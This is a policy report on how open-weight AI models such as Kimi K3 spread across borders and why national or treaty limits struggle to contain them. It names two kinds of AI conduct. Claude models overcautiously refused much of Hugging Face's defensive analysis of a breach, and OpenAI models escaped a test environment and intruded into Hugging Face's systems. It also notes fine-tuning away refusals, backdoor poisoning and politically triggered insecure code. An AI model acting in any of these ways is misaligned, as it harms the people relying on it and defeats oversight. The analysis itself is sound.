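# International Coordination on Frontier AI Risk and the Cross-Border Spread of Open-Weight Models

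## What open-weight models are and how they spread

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone in any country can download the weights, run the model on their own computers, change it and pass it on without asking the developer. Companies in China, the United States and Europe release models this way. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and governments have begun to discuss common limits on them out of concern that they could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, or could escape human control. Such limits usually work by ordering someone to stop. A developer can comply if the model runs only on its own servers, but it cannot stop thousands of other people from using copies they have already downloaded.

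### Weights, training and safeguards

A language model is a very large formula with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The developer sets them through training, which involves feeding the model text, comparing the word it predicts next with the word that actually follows, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this across trillions of words takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The result is a file that contains almost everything the developer paid for and can be copied for almost nothing.

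Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a model to summarise patient notes, and someone else might fine-tune the same model to answer questions that its developer trained it to refuse. In distillation, one model trains on another's answers and picks up some of its skills. This requires only the answers, so a model behind a paid service can be distilled too, though the operator can notice a customer who asks millions of systematic questions and close the account.

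Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. A developer can train the model to refuse such tasks, and can also surround it with software that screens requests and answers, keeps logs and flags abusive accounts. Publishing the weights releases the trained refusals but not the surrounding software, which stays on the developer's servers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can then train the refusals away. Users can also weaken refusals by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training through fine-tuning that looked harmless.

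### Open-weight, open-source and closed

A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer, and customers use it by sending requests over the internet. Other models fall between closed and fully open, because a developer can publish some parts of a model and keep others private. *AI openness*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, sorts these parts into code, documentation and data, and counts the weights as data.

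Open-source AI, in the strict sense, means that the developer has released enough of the code, weights and information about training data for others to study and rebuild the model. Few leading models qualify. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is typical. Anyone can download its weights, but NVIDIA's page for the model lists the training data and how Moonshot collected it as undisclosed. Outsiders can therefore run and alter K3 but cannot rebuild it or check what it was trained on. Journalists often call such models open source anyway, as *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) does. The programmer Simon Willison, in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), credits Moonshot with making no attempt to call its licence "open source".

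The weights matter most for questions of control, because a person who has them can repurpose a model without the training data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) therefore treats publishing the weights alone as an open release. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, a Chinese developer that publishes its own weights, so at least one company to which the definition applies supports it.

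### The steps of a release

Developers often keep a model closed for a period before releasing its weights. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), offered K3 through the company's apps and paid service and promised the weights by 27 July. Before releasing the weights, Moonshot had every control that the developer of a closed model has. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to powerful models, lists these controls: the developer can monitor use, cap requests, detect odd activity, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards and shut the model down. A developer that discovers attackers using its closed model can withdraw it from everyone within an hour.

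On 27 July, Moonshot then uploaded the files to Hugging Face, an American platform that serves as the main public library for AI models. Until then, the company could still change its mind. It could also have asked people to identify themselves or accept terms before downloading, as Meta has done for its Llama models, but such requirements have no effect on what happens to a file after it is downloaded.

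Download records show only part of how a model spreads. Hugging Face displays a download count for each model, but its internal records are more precise. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a history of downloads since June 2020, uses the internal records for that reason. Hugging Face therefore knows more about a model's spread than outside observers do. But neither the platform nor the developer can tell from a download whether the file went to a university, a bank or a criminal, or what the recipient did with it.

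Once a model is released, further copies follow. DD54, a Hugging Face account with no evident tie to Moonshot AI, has a *Kimi K3* page that duplicates the original and gives commands for loading the model from the duplicate. Dell carries K3 in a catalogue for buyers of its servers and reproduces Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, which links to ModelScope, a Chinese counterpart to Hugging Face. Moonshot can delete its own page and ask other sites to delete theirs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of scientists, judges that removal from the big platforms is a significant barrier to casual malicious users. But removal does not stop a determined malicious user if anybody has kept the file or posted it elsewhere.

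Engineers also make smaller versions. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer binary digits, which loses a little accuracy and saves a lot of space. Red Hat cut the weights of an earlier Kimi model from 16 bits to 4, which reduced the file size and the memory needed to run it by about 75 percent (*Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16*, 2025). K3 has already been converted in this way. NVIDIA made a version in its own format, according to *Kimi K3*, the manual for SGLang, a program that runs models. *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* is another conversion. Every conversion produces a file with different contents, so a platform that searched for exact copies of Moonshot's original would miss it.

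Fine-tuned versions are even harder to track. Hugging Face lets uploaders label a new model with the model it was derived from, and *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the open-model ecosystem, uses that label to count descendants. The count excludes models with five or fewer downloads. It also excludes versions whose makers left the label blank or never uploaded them, which are the versions a safety official would most want to know about. Some harmful versions are public, though, and a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that there are numerous open-weight models fine-tuned specifically to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

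Most people who use a large open-weight model rent access from a company that has downloaded it. Willison recorded that on the day the K3 weights were released, the marketplace OpenRouter was already offering the model from seven providers, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each provider can monitor its customers and cut them off, much as the developer of a closed model can. Moonshot cannot see that traffic, but its licence requires any business that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, affiliates included, to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially.

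That clause protects Moonshot's income, and it binds firms with lawyers and something to lose. Terms against misuse are much harder to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

Finally, companies build the weights into products that may not name the model. Moonshot's licence for the earlier Kimi K2 required a product to display the model's name only if it had more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, so customers of smaller products might have no way of knowing which model they were using. Flaws are also harder to fix once the weights are in other companies' products. The operator of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, but when the developer of an open-weight model publishes a corrected version, each company using the model decides whether to install it.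 Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications are built on a few base models, one uncorrected flaw can cause failures in all of those applications at the same time.

Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't take them back afterward. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that developers should therefore take any measures against risk before release. Many users want open weights precisely because nobody can take the model away from them.

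### Kimi K3: cheap to copy, expensive to run

K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, as measured by Hyperstack, a company that rents out computing power and downloaded them. Moonshot published the model's 2.8 trillion weights in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. At exactly 4 bits each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes. About half of the difference comes from the format, which adds an 8-bit scaling factor to each block of 32 weights. This raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight and the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The rest is probably due to layers that Moonshot kept at higher precision.

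A 1.56-terabyte model takes about three and a half hours to transfer over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, which many households can buy. It also fits on a two-terabyte portable drive. To stop it at a border, a government would have to inspect every such drive and every encrypted connection.

To run the model, its weights must be held in the fast memory of specialised chips called accelerators. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, made up of many sub-networks of which it uses only a few at a time, in this case 16 out of 896. Each token passes through only 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion weights. This reduces computation but not the memory needed in an ordinary deployment, because the next token may need a different 16 sub-networks and all of them must be ready. A server with eight 192-gigabyte accelerators has 1,536 gigabytes of memory, which Spheron, another rental firm, points out is about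 25 gigabytes too little even to load the model. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the team behind a widely used program for serving models, K3 "can barely fit" on one server with eight of NVIDIA's larger B300 chips, and needs at least sixteen of the 192-gigabyte kind. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators to serve it efficiently.

Smaller models need far less. The sizes below are plain arithmetic at 4 bits per weight, and published files run somewhat larger.

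| Model | Weights | Size at 4 bits | Download at 1 gigabit per second | Hardware to run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB (1,561 GB as published) | 3 hours (3.5 as published) | 8 to 32 data-centre accelerators, depending on type |
| Mistral Large 4 | about 1 trillion | 500 GB | 67 minutes | 8 data-centre accelerators in Mistral's examples |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | about 120 billion | 60 GB | 8 minutes | 1 data-centre accelerator |
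| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | about 20 billion | 10 GB | under 2 minutes | a good laptop with 16 GB of memory |

The hardware barrier to running K3 is easy to overstate. Hyperstack ran the model on 32 older H100 chips, which were not on vLLM's list of minimum configurations, and the rented cluster cost $64 an hour. That is roughly $1,500 a day, which is too much for a hobbyist to sustain but a minor expense for a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group. The hardware doesn't have to be American either, since SGLang's manual includes settings for Huawei's Ascend chips. Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger of misuse of the very largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, who can pay for the machines and the people to run them. That seems right for anyone who wants to use K3 unobserved, but a person who doesn't mind a host seeing their requests can use the same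 model for a few dollars.

### Who publishes leading open-weight models

Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba (with its Qwen series) and Z.ai (with GLM), publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Among American developers, OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open-weight models since 2019, and Meta, Google and Microsoft have all released open models that developers download in large numbers. *AI openness* reports that more than half of the foundation models on the market in 2025 had open weights. The best open models still trail the best closed ones, by less than a year according to the November 2025 update, and Moonshot concedes that K3 is behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

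Europe's main entrant is the French company Mistral AI. It opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its paid service on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on Hugging Face on 29 October, as news.at reported in *Mistral Large 4*. The licence allows fine-tuning and commercial use, but a company that wants to sell access to the model needs a separate agreement with Mistral. Mistral says that Large 4 has the highest score of any Western open-weight model on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but that Chinese open models score higher.

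## Why one country's rules do not contain a released model

A government can give orders to people and companies on its territory, and it has some leverage over foreigners who keep money there or want to sell there. Open-weight models easily spread beyond its reach. A company can train a model in one country and store the weights in a second for users in a hundred others, and each government controls only the part of that process within its borders.

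### Jurisdiction

Moonshot AI is based in Beijing, so the Chinese government could have forbidden it to publish Kimi K3, but the American government could not. It could have ordered Hugging Face, an American company, to refuse the files, but Moonshot could then have used ModelScope in China, where people in the United States could have downloaded them.

Closed models are different because one company keeps the weights. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving foreigners access to two new models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Neither Washington nor Beijing could now shut down K3 worldwide by giving Moonshot an order. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S.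 and Chinese AI Models* tells corporate buyers that the main structural difference between the two countries' products is that Washington can cut off the leading American models, while anyone can host the leading Chinese ones anywhere.

Governments can still put pressure on a foreign developer. The United States has an Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell to the companies on it. In July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the list. A government can also shut a developer out of its market or freeze its assets. Such threats matter more to a company that wants foreign customers or chips than to one that can earn enough in its home market or whose own government wants the model published. They also don't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

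The developer's home government therefore has the most control, but only over models its companies have not yet published. New Chinese export controls, for example, could not recall K3. When a proposal for such controls appeared in the autumn of 2026, Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, interpreted it as a sign that Beijing was letting models leave the country for now while showing that it could stop them.

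### Who pays for restraint

A country that forbids its developers to publish their models immediately loses users and influence to foreign competitors. An article in Lawfare reports that on the marketplace OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. These models are also cheap, so the figure doesn't measure how much business American firms lost because of American caution. But it suggests that customers won't wait for a developer whose government restricts it.

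Banning other countries' models has drawbacks. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that a ban on Chinese models would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and points to the higher prices that followed American tariffs on Chinese electric cars. Meanwhile, *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes China as giving the weights away, gaining customers for the products and services around them, and profiting from the dependence that follows, an approach it compares to Huawei's in telecoms.

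The benefit of restraint is much less certain, because it disappears if one other capable developer publishes a similar model. The economist Scott Barrett described this kind of problem in a chapter of *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), a volume from the International Task Force on Global Public Goods. A public good is something that nobody can be prevented from enjoying and that isn't used up when someone enjoys it. Barrett sorts public goods by how countries' efforts combine. Reducing greenhouse gases is a "summation" good, because a tonne cut in any country counts the same. The knowledge of how to make polio vaccine is a "best-shot" good, because one country's discovery serves everyone. With a "weakest-link" good, everyone's protection depends on the country that does least.

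Barrett's clearest example of a weakest-link good is disease eradication, which fails if a single country doesn't eliminate the disease. He also includes defence against bioterrorism, because a pathogen released in any country threatens all the others. Keeping a dangerous model unpublished has the same structure, but it is easier in one respect. Only countries with a developer able to train the model need to restrain anyone, whereas every country had to be free of smallpox.

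Barrett expects governments to spend less on preventing a bioterrorist attack and more on limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines. Each country receives only a fraction of the worldwide benefit of its own precautions, and it can't count on other countries to take theirs. By the same reasoning, a government acting alone might do better to protect its hospitals and banks against AI-assisted attacks than to restrict its own developers.

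Suppose a country gains B if nobody publishes a certain model and loses C by restraining its own developers. If q is the chance that every other capable country refrains, restraint is worthwhile only when q × B is greater than C. B therefore has to exceed C when q is 1, and twice C when q is one half. Once another country has published an equally capable model, q is zero and restraint gains the country nothing.

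Countries sometimes escape this trap. In Barrett's analysis of smallpox, the last country with the disease has a strong reason to eliminate it, because doing so spares it the future cost of vaccinating its own people. Barrett calls this a coordination game, in which each country wants to do its part provided the others do theirs. The last potential publisher of a dangerous model would be in the same position if its government believed the model would badly hurt its own citizens. But the government might instead most prefer that its companies publish while everyone else refrains, since every user who wanted an open model would then have to use theirs. If all the capable countries have that preference, and all would still rather see no release than release by everyone, they face a prisoners' dilemma that good intentions alone won't resolve.

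### The odds that nobody publishes

Restraint can fail even when every country means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which each of twenty nations could cool the planet by spraying aerosols into the atmosphere. All twenty want what is best for the world. Nineteen conclude that spraying would do more harm than good, but one concludes the opposite and sprays. Under this "unilateralist's curse", when any member of a group can act for all, the most optimistic member decides the outcome.

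Their model has N agents who each estimate the value of an action. An estimate is the true value plus a random error, and an agent acts if its estimate comes out above zero. If the action is in fact harmful and each agent has probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the probability that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the errors are normally distributed and the true value is one standard deviation below zero. Each agent then has about a 16 percent chance of getting the sign wrong, and with only four agents the chance that at least one acts is already about 50 percent. Even though no agent is biased, adding agents makes it more likely that one of them has made a large error in the optimistic direction.

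Suppose five states could each allow the release of a dangerous model, and each independently refrains with probability 0.9. The chance that all five refrain is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. In the other 41 percent of cases, at least one state allows a release, even though each government looks fairly reliable on its own. If one of the five adopts a ban that never fails, the chance of no release rises only to 66 percent. To reach 90 percent, each state would have to refrain with a probability of about 0.98.

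| Number of capable states | Each refrains with probability 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |

*Chance that nobody publishes, if the states decide independently*

States also face the choice again with every generation of models. At the same odds, the chance of no release from any of the five states would be 35 percent over two generations and 21 percent over three.

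The 0.9 is illustrative and doesn't describe any real government. Five states is probably too many for the very largest models today. The Atlantic Council observes that the strongest open-weight models since 2025 have come from Chinese labs, that American companies could publish stronger ones if they chose to, and that developers in other countries are some way behind. With two states, the chance that nobody publishes is 81 percent.

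But counting states makes sense only where governments decide on releases. Without a national rule, each company decides for itself, and China alone has several capable developers. Bostrom and colleagues give an example of how counting governments can mislead. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have had the secret of the hydrogen bomb, and all of them kept it. Then the staff of a magazine, *The Progressive*, pieced the mechanism together and published it. A national law on AI releases would help by replacing several companies' decisions with one. But as Bostrom and colleagues point out, when everybody defers to national law, the same problem arises between nations, and the nation most optimistic about an action is the most likely to permit it.

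More countries also become able to train a given model over time. National Law Review cites evaluations by CAISI, a testing body within the US government, which placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026 and rated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. If only one country can train a certain model, others may be able to do so within months. An article in Just Security similarly argues that export controls in general may gain time but are unlikely to succeed when developers on every continent are adapting and improving open models.

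The weakest assumption is that the five states decide independently, because governments read the same test results and watch what their rivals do. If each state refrained with probability 0.9 and all five always made the same choice, the chance that nobody publishes would be 90 percent. If instead no two of them ever published the same kind of model, because each wanted to be the only one offering it, the chance would fall to 50 percent. Any other pattern of dependence gives a figure within that range, and the 59 percent that assumes independence is close to the bottom of it.

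Uren reported on 24 July 2026 that the American and Chinese governments had both signalled plans to rein in open-weight models, a sign that the two leading states might move together. But a week earlier, according to the Atlantic Council, President Xi Jinping had opened a conference in Shanghai by urging countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. If Beijing's policy governs what most of the likely publishers do, the outcome depends far more on that policy than on the number of companies.

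This argument assumes that publishing would do more harm than good. If it would do more good, one willing publisher is enough, and the others' caution does little harm. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasises a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that history doesn't clearly favour going along with the group. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret record of the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better, and that earlier societies may have discouraged independent action too strongly for other reasons. The objection has some force for ordinary model releases, where people disagree about whether the effect is good or bad. It is much weaker for a model that tests have shown would seriously help someone make a biological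 weapon, because nobody could reverse a mistaken release.

### What a government can do after publication

Governments can restrict the chips needed to train a model, and the developer's government can forbid its release. Once the weights are public, a government has to work through whoever it can still reach: the developer, download sites, cloud companies, businesses that use the model, and individuals. Khawam argues that export controls can still help after release, but only at the right chokepoints.

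Regulating the developer, the obvious target, does little to control a model that has already been released. A government can fine the developer, make it delete its own page or demand tests of its next model, but the developer has no means of supervising people who already have the file, and they can ignore its terms. Few developers even try to restrict use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found acceptable-use policies for only 21.2 percent of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, and permissive licences for 61.4 percent. Licences such as Apache 2.0 grant such broad rights that a separate list of forbidden uses has little legal force, and American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

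A government could order developers to check who downloads a model, but a Just Security article argues that such export controls would destroy the core of open access. The January 2025 US export rule on model weights avoided the issue by exempting any model its developer had already published, according to the forum post *The Open Weight Paradox*.

Download sites are easier to control because only a few of them matter. The US government could order Hugging Face, where most people look first, to remove a model overnight. But the order wouldn't cover ModelScope or copies that users send each other, and Hugging Face would have to find converted versions under other names. To evade the ban, a user would have to find another source and, for K3, wait a few hours for the download. This would hardly inconvenience anyone determined to get the model, though it might well deter someone who was merely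 curious.

For the largest models, cloud companies are a better place to intervene, since few people own the hardware to run them and the companies that rent it out have billing records. A government can forbid those companies to sell access to the model and require them to close the accounts of customers who run it themselves. But such customers are hard to find, because anyone who rents bare machines can load any file onto them, and the cloud company would have to inspect the files to discover K3.

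Foreign hosts remain available too. At K3's prices, a serious criminal group could afford to buy access from one or rent a private cluster abroad. A model that fits on a laptop can run without a cloud company.

National rules have the most effect on businesses that build models into their products. Banks and software companies have premises, auditors and reputations, so most will obey a ban without being inspected. An article in National Law Review already warns companies exposed to US export controls that how they use a Chinese model can itself create a risk of violation. But a company may have trouble telling what model it is using. The same article says that Alibaba's Qwen family forms the base of roughly 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, and Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose in any standard form which earlier models influenced their own. A dishonest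 company can rename the file and claim the model as its own work. This takes no technical effort, but the company risks fines and lost contracts if an employee reports it.

A government can outlaw individuals' possession of a model or particular uses of it, but it then has to find the offenders. A model on a private computer can run without an internet connection, so the police would normally learn of it only after some other crime or during a search for another reason. If the model is small, evading the law costs almost nothing for anyone who already owns a good laptop.

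People disagree about how much a ban with so many gaps would achieve. The AI reporter Tony Peng argues that an American ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would keep downloading. MacCarthy (2026) quotes Peng and disagrees with him in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. MacCarthy calls a general ban on open models a "terrible idea", but he would outlaw individual models that fail a safety assessment, and he thinks the government could enforce this through platforms and cloud providers. He points out that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse material even though some people break those laws. He argues that a ban would push a dangerous model underground, where ordinary companies would avoid it as they avoid stolen credit cards.

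MacCarthy is surely right about ordinary companies, and this matters because harms such as fraud or bad medical advice grow with the number of people who use a model. A ban that turns most of them away prevents much of the harm. He is less convincing when he says that bad actors would have to go through a platform like Hugging Face or servers from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, since ModelScope and foreign hosts offer the same services. His comparison with guns also makes a ban look easier than it is, because each gun must be manufactured and carried across the border, while copying a file costs almost nothing. The users who get around a ban are likely to be the determined ones, so if one capable group could cause a disaster by itself, say by releasing an engineered virus, a ban that stopped 99 users out of 100 could leave the danger almost unchanged.

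NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter that opposes bans, concedes that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It argues that defenders need capable models when attackers have them. A ban that only the law-abiding obey would indeed restrict defenders first. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends dropping export controls that miss their aims and focusing instead on the firms that provide access to models, which it considers often best placed to act. This is sensible for the many users who rent access, but it does not cover people who run the weights themselves.

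### Agreements that leave out a capable publisher

MacCarthy attributes the enforcement problem to facilities, companies and customers outside American jurisdiction, and he proposes international cooperation, above all with China. An agreement would help, but like a national rule, it would not bind states outside it. Suppose four of the five states in the earlier example sign a treaty and keep it perfectly. The chance that nobody publishes rises from 59 to 90 percent, which is the chance that the fifth state refrains. If the fifth state leans towards release and has only a 50 percent chance of refraining, the overall chance is also 50 percent, and no further promises among the other four can raise it.

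The treaty might even make the fifth state more eager to publish. Barrett describes "trade leakage": when countries cut pollution, their industries' costs rise and dirty production shifts to countries that have made no cuts. Similarly, if four states held back, the fifth would have the whole market for the strongest open models, and developers who could no longer publish at home would have a reason to move there.

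Barrett suggests that a treaty may be the wrong instrument for weakest-link goods, because these often require every state to take part and any state is free to stay out. The world did eradicate smallpox, but a history of the campaign that he cites judged that it only narrowly succeeded. An agreement on open weights would need far fewer members, but they would have to agree on which models to hold back. Özcan and colleagues compared practice in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, and found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced models.

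Bostrom and colleagues propose that everyone able to act should vote and accept the majority's decision. In one of their examples, five nations could each carry out a geoengineering project. Four agree to abide by a vote, but the fifth wants to vote and still intends to go ahead whatever the result. The four could write a treaty that takes effect only when the fifth joins, so that none of them is bound while the fifth remains free to act. The fifth could then block the treaty by refusing to join, which Bostrom and colleagues regard as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If four countries restricted AI models without the fifth, they could postpone a public release only until a developer in the fifth country trained a comparable model.

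## The case for keeping model weights open across borders

On 24 July 2026, eight days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies published an open letter asking American policymakers not to ban open-weight models. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reads the letter as an attempt to prevent a ban, and thinks that worry is reasonable after the US government's intervention against Claude Fable 5.

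Many of the signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. As *The State of AI* points out, NVIDIA sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models, and Microsoft hosts open models alongside the closed ones it sells. Anthropic, which had not signed, sells closed models, and a ban on Chinese weights would remove some of its cheapest competitors. But a company's business model doesn't fully predict its position. Google and OpenAI, whose models are also mostly closed, joined within days, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

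### Inspection and defence

The signatories argue that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Anyone who has the weights can test the exact version others use, as often as they like and without the developer's permission. A Brookings commentary from August 2026 adds that only a closed model's developer can examine how it works inside.

Outside testers have already found serious faults in Chinese models. A 2025 study by the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned a subject such as Tibet or the Uyghurs, even if the subject had nothing to do with the code. In June 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. *An American Answer to China's Open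 AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, cites these results as reasons to distrust Chinese models, but they also show that outsiders can find faults a developer hasn't disclosed. Testers could run similar experiments through a paid service, though the developer could then see their questions and close their accounts.

The main objection is that publishing weights reveals much less than publishing software code, because weights are billions of numbers that programmers can't read as they would code. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute found that as few as 250 poisoned training documents can plant a "backdoor", which changes a model's behaviour in response to a particular trigger. The Manhattan Institute doubts that anyone can verify that a model has no backdoor, although it knows of no public evidence that a state has planted one in a Chinese model.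 Defenders of openness can reply that buyers of closed models face the same uncertainty with fewer ways to investigate. That is true, but testing a published model helps most with flaws that users can work around, such as insecure code, and much less if it reveals that the model can help make a weapon.

A breach at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports the letter's argument that defenders need capable models too. OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment broke into the company's systems. Hugging Face first asked Claude Opus and Fable to help analyse the intrusion, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards blocked requests to study an attack as if they were requests to launch one. Hugging Face then used NVIDIA's compressed version of GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, which it could run on its own servers. Brookings credits that model with helping to reveal how the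 intrusion happened.

Attackers can use GLM-5.2 too, and the developers of closed models could give vetted security teams a version that refuses less. But vetting is of little use unless it happens before an attack, and a small hospital or a company in an unfriendly country might never qualify. The victim of a break-in may also not want to send the details to another company. The Hugging Face case shows that open weights can help a defender when closed models refuse its requests, though it doesn't establish whether defenders gain more than attackers overall.

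### Competition and prices

If only the developer can run a model, the developer sets the price. Once the weights are public, any company with servers can offer the same model, and the Manhattan Institute argues that competition between these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. On Kimi K3's first day, however, most hosts charged the same price as its developer, Moonshot, whose licence terms for large hosts may limit how far the price falls. Competition should lower prices more under permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which cover 81 percent of Chinese releases with more than 20 billion weights but only 29 percent of American ones.

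Open weights let start-ups build a product without paying to train a model from scratch. Cursor, an American coding company valued at $29.3 billion in November 2025, revealed in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model partly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (Taipei Times, 2026). A partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that, among companies that pitch to the firm and use open-source AI, about 80 percent use Chinese models.

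One objection is that the low prices may not last. In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) attribute the Chinese strategy partly to a wish to undermine American developers' revenue and partly to an ability to absorb large research costs. They also say distillation has lowered training costs. If customers switch to a cheap model trained on the outputs of an expensive one, the expensive model's developer has less money to build the next. The letter's signatories want laws against unlawful extraction of value from closed models, but defend distillation in general as a normal technique.

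Customers who already have a model's weights have some protection against price increases, because they can switch to another host that serves the same model. It is much less certain whether developers can pay for the next model by giving away the current one. Brookings cites Linux and Android as open systems that supported very profitable businesses, but concedes that investors have put far less money into open-weight companies than into OpenAI and Anthropic. Some developers earn the money back through paid services, according to Sharma. Alibaba uses Qwen to attract customers to its cloud service, and Moonshot's revenue from its paid service has reportedly tripled since K3 came out.

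The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade to get more open models from American companies. The leading developers have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, which would let them cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models, without being sued for collusion. Under the proposal, a developer that used this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passed an independent risk evaluation. American companies currently publish weights when it suits them, so other businesses can't plan around the next release.

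The difficulty is choosing which models to publish. They would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to release, and of little use to anyone trying to copy the developer's best work. The Manhattan Institute believes that such models exist but admits that the range may be narrow. That range is probably shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the best open Chinese models are four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months in 2025. An American model that beat them would have to be close to the frontier, where a risk evaluation is most likely to find something alarming. If it did, the evaluator would have to delay the release, which would defeat the purpose of a schedule, or face pressure to approve it. A developer might also decide that the antitrust protection wasn't worth what it had to give up in return.

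### Private data and local languages

A hospital that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to send patient records to another company. The provider of a closed model can promise by contract not to keep the records, but the hospital has to trust the provider and the courts of the provider's country. A model run locally also keeps working when the network is slow or down, which Brookings considers essential for uses such as steering a search-and-rescue drone. These benefits come mainly from smaller models, since few hospitals could afford the hardware for K3.

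Open weights also let people adapt a model to a language its developer neglected. In March 2026 the Japanese internet company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, a model of about 700 billion weights optimised for Japanese, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Rakuten (2026) calls it Japan's largest high-performance AI model. In Europe, Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six national or regional projects built wholly or partly on Mistral's models, including Bulgaria's BgGPT and Poland's PLLuM.

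An adapted model can keep its original developer's political biases. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, even in English and when the testers ran downloaded weights. Fulcrum, a Singapore commentary site, argues that language models can be retrained fairly easily, citing R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained further to remove such biases. Users of closed models have no equivalent remedy. But retraining corrects only the biases that somebody thought to look for, and few people checking a model for propaganda would have tested whether the word "Tibet" in a prompt made its code less secure.

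### Countries that cannot train their own models

Most countries cannot realistically train a frontier model. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an April 2026 paper by Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research showing that only 39 countries host a public cloud region and only 30 of those have the chips used for AI. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 percent. Other countries can rent access to a foreign model, but they have to adapt one with public weights if they want a copy that a foreign government cannot switch off.

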